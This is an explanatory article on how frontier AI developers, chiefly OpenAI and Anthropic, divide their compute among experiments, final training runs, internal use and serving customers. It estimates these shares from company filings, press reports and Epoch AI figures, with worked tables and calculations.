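# How frontier AI developers divide their compute among experiments, training and product inference

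## What AI companies use their computing power for

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the industry calls them frontier developers. They do nearly all of this work on AI chips, which carry out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. "Compute" usually means the capacity these chips provide. Many of the chips can switch between jobs, training a new model one week and answering customers' questions the next. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. They rent capacity from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, largely on contracts of several years, so each has a roughly fixed amount to divide in any given month. Anthropic described compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" in the filing for its public share sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO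 filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

AI companies divide their computing power mainly between research and development (R&D) and serving. R&D covers everything a developer does to make new models, plus its own staff's use of existing ones. Serving, also called product inference, means running finished models for paying and free users. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the independent research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between the two, while Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute bill for the first half of 2026 on serving. Both categories include several different kinds of work.

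### From an idea to a customer

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model produces useful text. Work on a new model starts with ideas for improving this process. For example, a researcher might suspect that ordering the training data differently would produce a better model with the same amount of compute. She tests this by training two small models, one with each ordering, and comparing their errors. One such test uses little compute compared with training a full-sized model, but a developer has many researchers with many ideas to test, and plenty of those ideas fail.

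Some ideas that improve a small model don't improve a large one. Before a big training run, the team therefore combines the changes that have worked so far, trains a series of increasingly large models with them, and extrapolates the results to the size it intends to build. These trial runs count as experiment compute, as do the small tests and the training of any larger models that the developer finishes but never releases.

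Preparing training data also takes computing power. Developers run existing models to produce synthetic data, such as practice problems, worked solutions and cleaner versions of web pages, and to filter out low-quality text. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies publish audited accounts of how they use their chips. They count generating and filtering data, along with experiments and training itself, as work that makes models more capable.

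The developer then carries out the final training run, which produces the released model. The first and usually longest phase is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Post-training follows, and much of it is now reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at each of a large set of tasks, such as repairing a faulty program. An automatic check or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

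Before release, staff test the model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour by running it on long sets of questions and simulated jobs. The one public figure for safety work as a whole, including research as well as tests, comes from Anthropic. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a page from September 2026, lists compute allocation as one of three things the company would report on. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that safety took about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute in a sample week, 13 to 20 July 2026, and about 12% of the compute for research that AI systems carried out. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, the Reuters reporter Soni noted in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The figures cover one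 week at one company and rely on that company's own classification.

Once a model is on sale, every user question requires new computation. Developers also run smaller models, called safeguard classifiers, to check the traffic for misuse. Dean and Larsen put these classifiers in their own category because they neither answer the customer nor improve the next model. They also count chips sitting idle as spares, in machines under repair or in new racks not yet in use. Developers still pay for much of this idle capacity, so a breakdown that omits it will not add up to the full bill.

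### Why "training versus inference" misleads

In the technical sense, training changes a model's parameters, while inference runs a model with its parameters fixed to get an output, whoever the output is for. People often use the words differently when they describe how AI companies divide their compute, with "training" meaning building models and "inference" meaning selling them.

AI developers use inference for research and development as well as for serving customers. Reinforcement learning is the clearest example. Every attempt a model makes at a task is inference, and a single attempt at a hard programming problem can run to many thousands of words. Only the adjustment to the model afterwards is training in the strict sense. Developers also use inference to produce almost all synthetic data and to run most safety tests. A developer could therefore use most of its chip-hours for inference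 but only a small part of them for customers, so an outsider who knew only the inference share would know very little about the R&D share.

Staff also use models directly, mainly as coding and research agents, which carry out multi-step jobs with software tools. According to Soni, about 30,000 such agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. This work uses the same kind of computation as serving paying customers, but it brings in no revenue. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic books its internal use of Claude, its family of models, under R&D, and the cost of running Claude for paying customers under cost of revenue, the accounting line for the cost of delivering a product. Dean and Larsen group evaluations, internal coding agents and the attempts in reinforcement learning as "internal inference", and then separate the part that makes models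 more capable from the part that does not.

Even when compute is divided by purpose, some categories overlap. Developers can train later models on some of customers' exchanges with current models, in which case the same chip-hour earns revenue and produces research data. Dean and Larsen propose that companies report this overlap as a labeled part of serving compute.

Internal inference is also why forecasters of AI progress care about how compute is divided. Many forecasts depend on automated researchers, AI systems that do research previously done by staff. Human researchers need chips only to test their ideas, but automated researchers also need chips to run. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there is nothing worth running on it. If a company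 multiplied its automated researchers, it would have to find capacity for them and their experiments in the same stock of compute that serves its customers. Forecasters who start from a company's total compute therefore have to assume how it is divided before they can estimate the speed of research. Outsiders may one day be able to check that assumption, since Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

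### Three measures of the same division

A statement such as "60% of compute goes to R&D" is incomplete until the reader knows whether the 60% is a share of spending, installed chips or operations performed.

Compute can be measured by how much the developer spends on it over some period. For Anthropic, this includes cloud fees, data-centre rent, equipment leases and energy bills, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Spending appears in accounts, but a dollar does not always buy the same amount of computing. An H100 on a one-year rental cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 during 2024, according to Epoch AI's documentation, and an August 2025 survey put the price at $1.30 on a three-year contract. Anthropic also pays more per unit when demand exceeds its capacity and it buys more at short notice.

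Installed capacity is the computing power a developer has available at a given moment. Since fleets mix chips of very different speeds, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI (2026) takes the peak number of 8-bit operations (low-precision arithmetic that suits AI work) that a chip can perform per second, divides it by the same figure for the H100, and multiplies by the number of chips. The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion such operations per second. Google's TPUv7 reaches about 2.3 times that, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, counts as about two-thirds of an H100. The unit ignores memory and the connections between chips, both of which matter a good deal for serving. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of an older scenario study, nevertheless treats processing speed as a strong proxy for inference capacity, though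 it describes speed as most directly relevant to training.

The number of operations performed measures how much arithmetic the chips actually did. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines the compute of a training run as the total number of operations needed to train the model. For a whole fleet, the number of operations is the rated speed multiplied by time and by utilisation, the share of the rated speed that a workload achieves. Utilisation is normally well below 100%, partly because a chip's arithmetic units can process data faster than its connections deliver it, as *Compute and AI Alignment* explains. Operations also differ somewhat between chips. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of an accelerator from the chip company FuriosaAI whose basic operation does more computation per unit of data than that of an ordinary graphics chip.

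A hypothetical company illustrates how much the three measures can differ. It rents 100,000 H100-equivalents. R&D uses 60,000 of them, rented on long contracts at an average of $1.40 an hour each. Serving uses the other 40,000, many of them rented at short notice, at an average of $2.10. In this example, R&D work runs at 40% of rated speed and serving at 20%, because chips that generate text spend more time waiting for data and customer demand falls at night.

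| Measure | R&D | Serving | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money per hour | $84,000 | $84,000 | 50% |
| Installed H100-equivalents | 60,000 | 40,000 | 60% |
| Operations, as H100s running at full rated speed | 24,000 | 8,000 | 75% |

All three percentages are correct. Their order depends on the invented prices and utilisation rates, and if the two prices were swapped, R&D would have a larger share of the money than of the chips. The share of operations can also change while the bill and the number of chips stay the same. If half of the R&D chips switched from ordinary training to generating attempts for reinforcement learning, at the same 20% utilisation as serving, R&D's operations would drop to the equivalent of 18,000 H100s at full speed and its share of operations to 69%.

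Comparisons between companies run into the same difficulty. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, about 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. But OpenAI estimated in a memo to its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity at the end of that year, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year, its Google and Amazon chips may be cheaper, its fleet may do less work per watt, or the two figures may rest on different accounting. The first explanation would apply to any fast-growing company, because spending is added up over the whole year while capacity is measured at the end of it. The 1.4 GW figure may also be inaccurate, since it is a competitor's estimate written for investors.

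### How much compute the developers have

OpenAI has disclosed more about its total compute than any other frontier developer. According to OpenAI figures relayed by Epoch AI, its capacity, measured in electrical power, was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Power roughly tripled each year, while computing capacity grew about fourfold each year by Epoch AI's estimate, from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000 and then 1.74 million. Computing capacity grew faster because newer chips do more computation per watt. For example, a GB200, from Nvidia's next generation after the H100, delivers about 2.5 times the H100's rated speed for about 1.4 times the power.

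To convert gigawatts to chips, Epoch AI assumed that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after a delay of up to two quarters for installation. It then checked the result by dividing OpenAI's spending by chip rental prices. This second method gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to the power-based estimate. For the end of 2024, it gives about a third more than the power-based estimate, though with a wide margin of error.

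Its estimates for five developers at the end of 2025 are as follows. They cover research, training and inference together.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
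| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals come from simulations that repeatedly draw a value for each uncertain input, and Epoch AI admits that some of those inputs are partly guesswork. The ranges for the top two, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, overlap so much that either could rank first. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies do not publish how much of their computing power goes to the AI labs.

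It is also unclear whether a developer's compute should include the chips that a cloud company uses to sell the developer's models on its own platform. Epoch AI counts these chips for Anthropic, which pays for them and books all the revenue, but not for OpenAI, which before 2026 did not pay for them and booked only 20% of the revenue. This choice could change either company's total by 10 to 25%. It also affects the estimated division of compute, since a developer may be unable to move these chips to research.

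OpenAI used around 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Their fleets have kept growing since. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

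## Research and customer service in the accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a breakdown of its chips by use. Outsiders estimate the division from the companies' accounts, which sort expenses into cost of revenue, research and development, sales and marketing, and general administration. Compute appears under several of these headings, mixed with salaries, advertising and other costs, so outsiders must first separate it.

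The main public document is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amendment of 2 November added unaudited third-quarter results. OpenAI has released nothing comparable. Its figures come from audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 that the independent journalist Ed Zitron saw and the Financial Times verified. Zitron published the main lines in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* sensibly treats these accounts as reported rather than filed, since the public cannot read the notes that would explain each line.

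The table gives the available figures in billions of dollars. Some rows cover compute alone and others cover all costs under a heading, so the shares are not directly comparable.

| Company and period | R&D | Serving | R&D share | What the figures include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2024, investor documents | 5.0 | 1.8 | 74% | Cloud compute only; Epoch AI scaled up the research part |
| OpenAI 2024, audited accounts | 7.81 | 2.65 | 75% | All R&D expenses, including salaries, against all cost of revenue |
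| OpenAI 2025, audited accounts | 19.18 | 7.50 | 72% | As above |
| OpenAI 2025, payments to Microsoft | 10.59 | 6.57 | 62% | Probably mostly compute; serving combines cost of revenue with sales and marketing; no other suppliers |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least 1.20 | at most 1.14 | at least 51% | Compute only; R&D includes staff use of Claude, serving includes free users |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 5.93 | at most 3.02 | at least 66% | As above |

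### OpenAI in 2024

The earliest figures come from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, which The Information and The New York Times reported. In them, OpenAI put its spending for the year at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI had amortised the research figure over "multiple years", spreading the cost of one year's research over the accounts of several.

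To estimate what OpenAI actually spent on research compute in 2024, Epoch AI assumed a two-year amortization schedule and doubled the $1 billion to $2 billion. It then added the $3 billion of training compute to get $5 billion of R&D compute, or 74% of the total. It combined the two categories because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research.

The two-year schedule is a guess, but changing it has little effect on the result. R&D would account for 69% of the total without any scaling and 77% with a three-year schedule. The inference figure is more doubtful because the documents predate the end of the year and relied on projections for the final quarter. Epoch AI considered $1.8 billion plausible because it would leave OpenAI a margin of roughly 50% after inference costs, on revenue of about $3.7 billion.

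The audited accounts show a cost of revenue of $2.65 billion for 2024, nearly 50% more than the inference estimate, and a gross margin of only 28%. Demand may have exceeded OpenAI's projections late in the year, and cost of revenue can also include expenses other than inference, such as customer support and payment processing. If all $2.65 billion was inference, R&D's share of compute drops from 74% to 65%, or to 60% if the research figure also stays at $1 billion. The $5 billion estimate for R&D compute is consistent with audited R&D spending of $7.81 billion, since it leaves $2.8 billion for salaries and other research costs.

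### OpenAI in 2025

OpenAI's revenue grew to $13.07 billion in 2025, and its costs grew to about $34 billion. Those costs consisted of $19.18 billion for R&D, $7.5 billion in cost of revenue, $5.73 billion for sales and marketing, and $1.57 billion for administration.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its main supplier of compute, are a better guide to how it used its chips than these totals, because the payments exclude salaries and advertising. Of the $17.2 billion it paid, OpenAI booked $10.59 billion (about 62%) to R&D, $6.05 billion to cost of revenue, $0.53 billion to sales and marketing, and $0.04 billion to administration. Zitron believes the R&D payments were most likely for training models. However, experiments and staff use of models need the same kind of capacity, so it is safer to read the figure as R&D compute in general.

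Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, as Cape Fear Advisors calculated, but only 55% of its R&D spending and 9% of its sales and marketing spending. The other $8.6 billion of R&D spending went to staff, other suppliers and anything else OpenAI classed as research. If OpenAI used some of that money to buy research compute from other cloud companies, R&D's share of all its compute could be higher than 62%. The share could be lower if other suppliers ran models for free users and OpenAI recorded the cost as marketing.

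### Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's filing includes its total spending on compute and infrastructure for all uses, a figure missing from the published lines of OpenAI's accounts. The total was $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware combined it with the other expense lines to calculate a lower limit on R&D compute.

The calculation for the first half of 2026 starts with the $8.95 billion and subtracts the whole cost of revenue, $2.38 billion, as if all of it paid for compute for paying customers. It then subtracts $0.64 billion, the most that Tom's Hardware thinks free access to Claude could have cost. The remaining $5.93 billion, or 66% of the total, must have gone to training, research and internal use. The true figure is probably higher, because any part of the cost of revenue that paid for something other than compute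 should not have been subtracted. For the first half of 2025, the same steps leave about $1.20 billion, or 51%.

Other figures from the filing suggest that the $0.64 billion allowed for free users is too high. Sales, marketing and partnership costs were $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing*, and $2.7 billion of that was an increase in fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude. If Anthropic books free access in this category, free users cost at most the remaining $0.47 billion, which raises the lower limit for R&D to 68%. Marketing and advertising also grew by $273 million. If none of that increase was compute, only about $0.2 billion remains for free users and the limit rises to 71%. The 2025 allowance of $119 million is just as generous, since Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books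 on what it costs* puts all sales, marketing and partnership costs for that half-year at $120 million.

Anthropic's R&D line also shows that expense totals can understate the share of compute used to serve customers. *Anthropic's S-1*, from the finance newsletter OnlyCFO, calculates that moving half of R&D spending into cost of revenue would cut Anthropic's gross margin for the first half of 2026 to about 55.5%. That margin implies total R&D spending of about $9.7 billion, of which compute made up between 61% and 68%. Serving paying customers accounted for 20% of combined cost of revenue and R&D, but up to 27% of actual compute. The table's rows for OpenAI's audited accounts have the same bias, since they also count researchers' salaries as compute.

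Compute was Anthropic's largest expense throughout. The company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. In the first nine months of 2026 it spent $18.8 billion out of $34.5 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, which cites the amended filing. It spent $9.86 billion of that in the third quarter, more than in the first two quarters combined.

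### Where the accounts put free users, staff and cloud partners

Free users need compute but bring in no revenue, so a company can treat the cost of serving them as marketing. This cost could be large for OpenAI. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users but only about 50 million subscribers. Yet OpenAI booked $0.53 billion of its payments to Microsoft under sales and marketing, less than a tenth of what it booked under cost of revenue. Free users may be cheap to serve, because they ask fewer questions and get smaller models. OpenAI may also book part of their use under cost of revenue, or serve them from other suppliers' chips. The published figures are consistent with all of these explanations. OpenAI's total sales and marketing bill grew fivefold in 2025, and $5.2 billion of it went to recipients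 other than Microsoft.

Anthropic's $5.93 billion covers its employees' use of coding agents as well as experiments and training. If employees run more agents, reported R&D compute rises even if the company runs no additional experiments. The 66% is a lower limit for R&D as a whole and does not measure how much of it went to experiments.

The two companies also account differently for models sold by cloud partners, which affects the comparison. Anthropic's accounts include the full price of these sales and the computing behind them, which Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, First Read* (2026) calls booking sales "gross". OpenAI's accounts before 2026 left out the computing and most of the price. A question to Claude through Amazon therefore added to Anthropic's serving costs, while the same question to an OpenAI model through Microsoft did not add to OpenAI's.

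This difference has become large enough to matter. Anthropic earned 11% of its revenue through cloud marketplaces in 2023 and, according to Hindustan Times, 48% in the first half of 2026. If those sales used 48% of the compute in Anthropic's cost of revenue, OpenAI's method would remove about $1.1 billion from both Anthropic's serving costs and its total compute, lowering paying customers' share of compute from 27% to 16%. The opposite adjustment for OpenAI is harder to make. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft hosted OpenAI's models on computing equivalent to at most about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. Adding that much to the payments to Microsoft would raise OpenAI's serving share in 2025 from 38% to 51%. Under either method, OpenAI used a larger share of its compute to serve customers in 2025 than Anthropic did in the first half of 2026.

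OpenAI's payments to Microsoft may also include a share of OpenAI's revenue, which would pay for the partnership, not for computing. Zitron's figures do not list such a share separately. If OpenAI paid Microsoft 10% of its revenue and booked it under cost of revenue, $1.3 billion of the $6.05 billion would not be compute, and R&D's share of the remaining payments would be 67%. At 20%, R&D's share would be 73%. These rates are illustrative, but any such payment would make R&D's share of compute spending higher than 62%.

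### Was OpenAI's compute evenly split in 2025?

The Microsoft payments suggest that R&D's share was larger than in the roughly even split that Epoch AI derived from reported figures. Reconciling the two requires some unusual assumptions.

If all of the $10.59 billion was compute, an even split between R&D and serving would require OpenAI to have spent at least as much on serving. Even if its entire $7.5 billion cost of revenue went to serving, OpenAI would have had to spend at least another $3.1 billion, more than half of its sales and marketing budget, on computing for free users. That would be enough only if it bought no R&D compute from anyone except Microsoft. Such spending is conceivable for a company with hundreds of millions of free users, but $2.6 billion of it would have had to go to other suppliers, because Microsoft received only $0.53 billion from the sales and marketing budget.

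Counting the computing behind Microsoft's own sales of OpenAI models could also close the gap. At the top of Epoch AI's range, it would bring R&D's share down to 49%. However, Epoch AI leaves this computing out of its estimate of OpenAI's fleet, and the amount may have been well below the top of the range. Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million in 2025. If this was OpenAI's 20% share of the sales, they came to about $1.5 billion, but computing at the top of the range, equal to a quarter of OpenAI's own, would have cost around $4 billion. This comparison is rough because the published figures do not show what the $303 million was for, and Microsoft may have used the models in products whose revenue it did not share.

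Press figures for OpenAI's total compute do not support an even split either. Epoch AI cites a reported $16.3 billion of cloud compute spending in 2025, and $10.59 billion is already 65% of that. The reported total is also less than OpenAI's payments to Microsoft alone, even though OpenAI had other suppliers. Either the press figure is too low or some of the money OpenAI paid Microsoft was not for compute, perhaps because it included a revenue share.

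An R&D share of about 60% of compute spending, or somewhat more, fits the accounts better than 50%. OpenAI could still have split the chips themselves evenly if it paid more per unit for research capacity than for the capacity that served customers, but there is no public evidence on those prices.

### How reliable the earlier press reports were

Until 2026, nearly everything outsiders knew about these companies' spending came from journalists with access to investor documents. Readers can now check some of those reports against the companies' accounts. The newsletter Augment Pulse records the press figures for Anthropic's first two quarters of 2026, and *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, records those for the third. The compute figures are those Epoch AI used in its estimates.

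| Figure | Press, $bn | Accounts, $bn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic compute, 2024 | 2.5 | about 2.4 | about −2% |
| Anthropic compute, 2025 | 6.8 | 7.33 | +8% |
| Anthropic revenue, first quarter 2026 | 4.8 | 4.73 | −1% |
| Anthropic revenue, second quarter 2026 (projection) | 10.9 | 11.56 | +6% |
| Anthropic operating profit, second quarter 2026 (projection) | 0.56 | 0.97 | +74% |
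| Anthropic revenue, third quarter 2026 | 16.8 | 16.96 | +1% |
| OpenAI inference, 2024, against cost of revenue | 1.8 | 2.65 | +47% |

The 2024 compute figure in the accounts column is approximate because it comes from Reuters' statement that compute spending tripled in 2025.

Press reports of total revenue and compute were within 8% of the accounts. The projected operating profit was much less accurate. Profit is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either changes it a great deal. The largest error in a cost figure, 47%, was for OpenAI's inference, the figure that matters most for dividing compute between research and customers. Some of that error may reflect a difference in definitions rather than a mistake, since the press figure covered only inference compute. Even so, press reports are not a reliable basis for identifying a change of a few percentage points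 in the serving share.

### Which way the serving share is moving

OpenAI's serving share appears to have risen from 26% in 2024, based on the investor documents and Epoch AI's scaling, to 38% in 2025, based on the payments to Microsoft. Much of this increase could come from the change of source. The share rises only from 35% to 36% if the 2024 figure uses the audited cost of revenue instead of the doubtful inference figure and, to match, the 2025 figure excludes the marketing payments.

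The audited expense lines for 2024 and 2025 can be compared on the same basis, though they include salaries. Cost of revenue was 25% of cost of revenue plus R&D in 2024 and 28% in 2025. If all sales and marketing is also counted as serving, the share rose from 32% to 41%. A revenue-sharing payment would weaken this evidence too. If OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue in both years and booked it under cost of revenue, removing that payment lowers the first measure to about 20% in each year. Epoch AI also concludes that R&D had a higher share in 2024, so serving's share probably did rise, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

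The evidence for a fall at Anthropic is much stronger, because both figures come from the same filing and cover the same costs. Cost of revenue fell from 44% of compute spending in the first half of 2025 to 27% in the first half of 2026. If the maximum for free users is included, the share fell from 49% to 34%. Serving costs more than doubled over that period, but total compute spending nearly quadrupled.

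The serving share probably fell. For it not to have fallen, free users would have to have cost nothing in 2025 and the maximum in 2026, and almost a quarter of the cost of revenue would have to have gone to something other than compute in 2025 and none of it in 2026. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* quotes the filing's statement that demand exceeds the compute available, so the fall does not mean that customers wanted less.

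This may have changed in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its compute bill, on the more expensive capacity that it buys at short notice. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that operating expenses came to $17.5 billion in all, about 65% more than the previous quarter's $10.6 billion. The company's ratio of revenue to compute spending also fell, but as Sacra's *Anthropic* points out, this ratio is not a gross margin, because the spending includes much more than serving customers.

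The third-quarter serving share has to be estimated from revenue. In the first half of the year, Anthropic's cost of revenue was about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. At the same rate, it would have been about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, or 25% of compute spending. For the share to return to the 44% of early 2025, serving would have had to cost about 26 cents per dollar of revenue. The more expensive short-term capacity probably pushed the cost above 15 cents, but the size of the increase depends on how Anthropic divided the expense of that capacity between customer use and research. The Tribune reports that Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near term, so the division of spending could keep changing because of prices even if the division of chips does not.

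## The share of research spending that goes to final training runs

R&D takes more than half of compute spending at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither company publishes how much of that R&D spending goes to final training runs. People who quote the cost of a frontier model, or debate legal thresholds for training compute, often mean the final run alone. If that run is a small part of the total, those figures leave out most of what the developer spent, and a competitor who already knew what worked could build a similar model for much less.

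The main public estimates come from Epoch AI, which began with OpenAI's spending in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) then applied much the same method to MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

### Putting a price on a final run

The researchers start with what a company spent on R&D compute over a year. They then list the models it released over a period starting one quarter later, because a developer pays for training some months before releasing the model. For example, they compare MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in calendar 2025. For each model they estimate the number of operations in the final run, including post-training. If a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned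 version of it, they count the base model's training only once.

The last step converts operations into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is in operations per second, so the part in brackets is the number of operations one chip completes in an hour, and dividing by it gives chip-hours. For nearly all the Chinese models, Denain and Wu use a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the rating of Nvidia's H800 chip for 16-bit arithmetic. They assume a utilisation of 15 to 35% for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

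The formula can be applied to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that training it took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If it took 2 × 10²⁵, and the chips ran at 30% utilisation and cost $2 an hour each, the run used about 19 million chip-hours and cost about $37 million.

For GPT-4.5, the most expensive model in the sample, Epoch AI used a shorter method, multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the price per chip-hour. It did this because it had better evidence about the size of the cluster and the length of the run, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, than about the number of operations. Its low and high values are the 10th and 90th percentiles of what it considers plausible.

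| Input | Low | High | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster size, H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 |
| Length of run, days | 90 | 165 | 122 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |

The geometric midpoint is the square root of the low value times the high value, which suits quantities that could be wrong by some factor in either direction. Together, the three midpoints give 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. Multiplying all the low values gives $130 million and all the high values $1.2 billion, but it would be a coincidence if all three estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and roughly log-normal, the cost has an 80% chance of being between about $205 million and $750 million.

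### The results for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

Final runs took a minority of R&D compute spending at all three companies.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million as published, about $180 million in the prospectus | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

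OpenAI's 9.6% share comes to $480 million, about four-fifths of which went to GPT-4.5. The other models OpenAI released in those twelve months, including GPT-4o, its first reasoning models and the video model Sora Turbo, together cost perhaps $90 million to train.

The published spending figure for MiniMax, $141 million, does not match the stated period of October 2024 to September 2025. MiniMax's draft prospectus gives $140.6 million as its spending on cloud services for training in calendar 2024. For the stated period, it implies $180 million, made up of $37.5 million in the last quarter of 2024 and $142.4 million in the first nine months of 2025. The published percentages fit the larger figure better. Denain and Wu estimate that the final run of Hailuo 02, MiniMax's video model, cost $18 million, or about 40% of the company's total for final runs. If final runs were 22.6% of spending,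 Hailuo 02 made up 44% of their total cost using the $180 million figure, and 56% using $141 million. The $141 million is therefore probably an error in the text that does not affect the 22.6%. If Denain and Wu did divide by $141 million, the correct share would be about 18%.

Hailuo 02 is also the most uncertain item in MiniMax's total, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models reduces MiniMax's share to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This share is a lower bound for the other models, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves any Hailuo experiments in the R&D total. Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in the first nine months of 2025. If it also used a third of the R&D compute, the other models' final runs took about 18% of the rest.

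Z.ai's share is probably a little too high for a different reason. Its $216 million covers only fees to outside compute suppliers, not the cost of hardware Z.ai owns, although Denain and Wu believe outside suppliers provided most of its research capacity.

### What the rest of the money pays for

By these estimates, about $4.5 billion of OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D compute did not go into the final training run of any released model. This money probably paid for small experiments, trial runs at increasing sizes, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. No public source gives an amount for any of these. MiniMax's prospectus comes closest to listing such costs, but it gives only one figure for training expenses, which covers architecture experiments, large-scale evaluation, early prototypes and the training of the company's foundation models.

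Trial runs for released models could account for only a small part of the $4.5 billion. If OpenAI had prepared for GPT-4.5 with three trial runs costing 1%, 3% and 10% as much as the final one, they would have added 14% to its cost, or about $55 million. A developer that spends nine dollars on other work for every dollar on final runs must run a great many such series, abandon some large models, or spend heavily on work such as data generation.

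Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's fleet allow a rough check in chips instead of dollars. The fleet grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000 during 2024, and R&D accounted for 74% of spending that year. If R&D also used 74% of the fleet, and the fleet grew at a steady rate, R&D had about 1.4 billion chip-hours. GPT-4.5's final run would have used 13% of those hours, compared with 8% of R&D compute spending. In the middle of the year, its cluster would have made up nearly a third of the fleet. A final run can therefore occupy a large part of a company's chips for four months and still be a small part of its research computing for the year.

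### How far errors could move the estimates

Whether a run counts as final depends on what the company does with the model afterwards. If a developer trains a full-sized model, finds it disappointing and shelves it, Denain and Wu count the run as experimentation, even though it cost as much as one for a released model. Counting such runs as final would bring the share to half of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 only if the company had shelved about five more models as expensive as GPT-4.5, or about three by the chip-hour estimate, which is hard to believe given the chips it had at the time. Denain and Wu also leave out models that were sold privately but never publicly released. They expect this to make little difference, since such models were probably adaptations of released ones.

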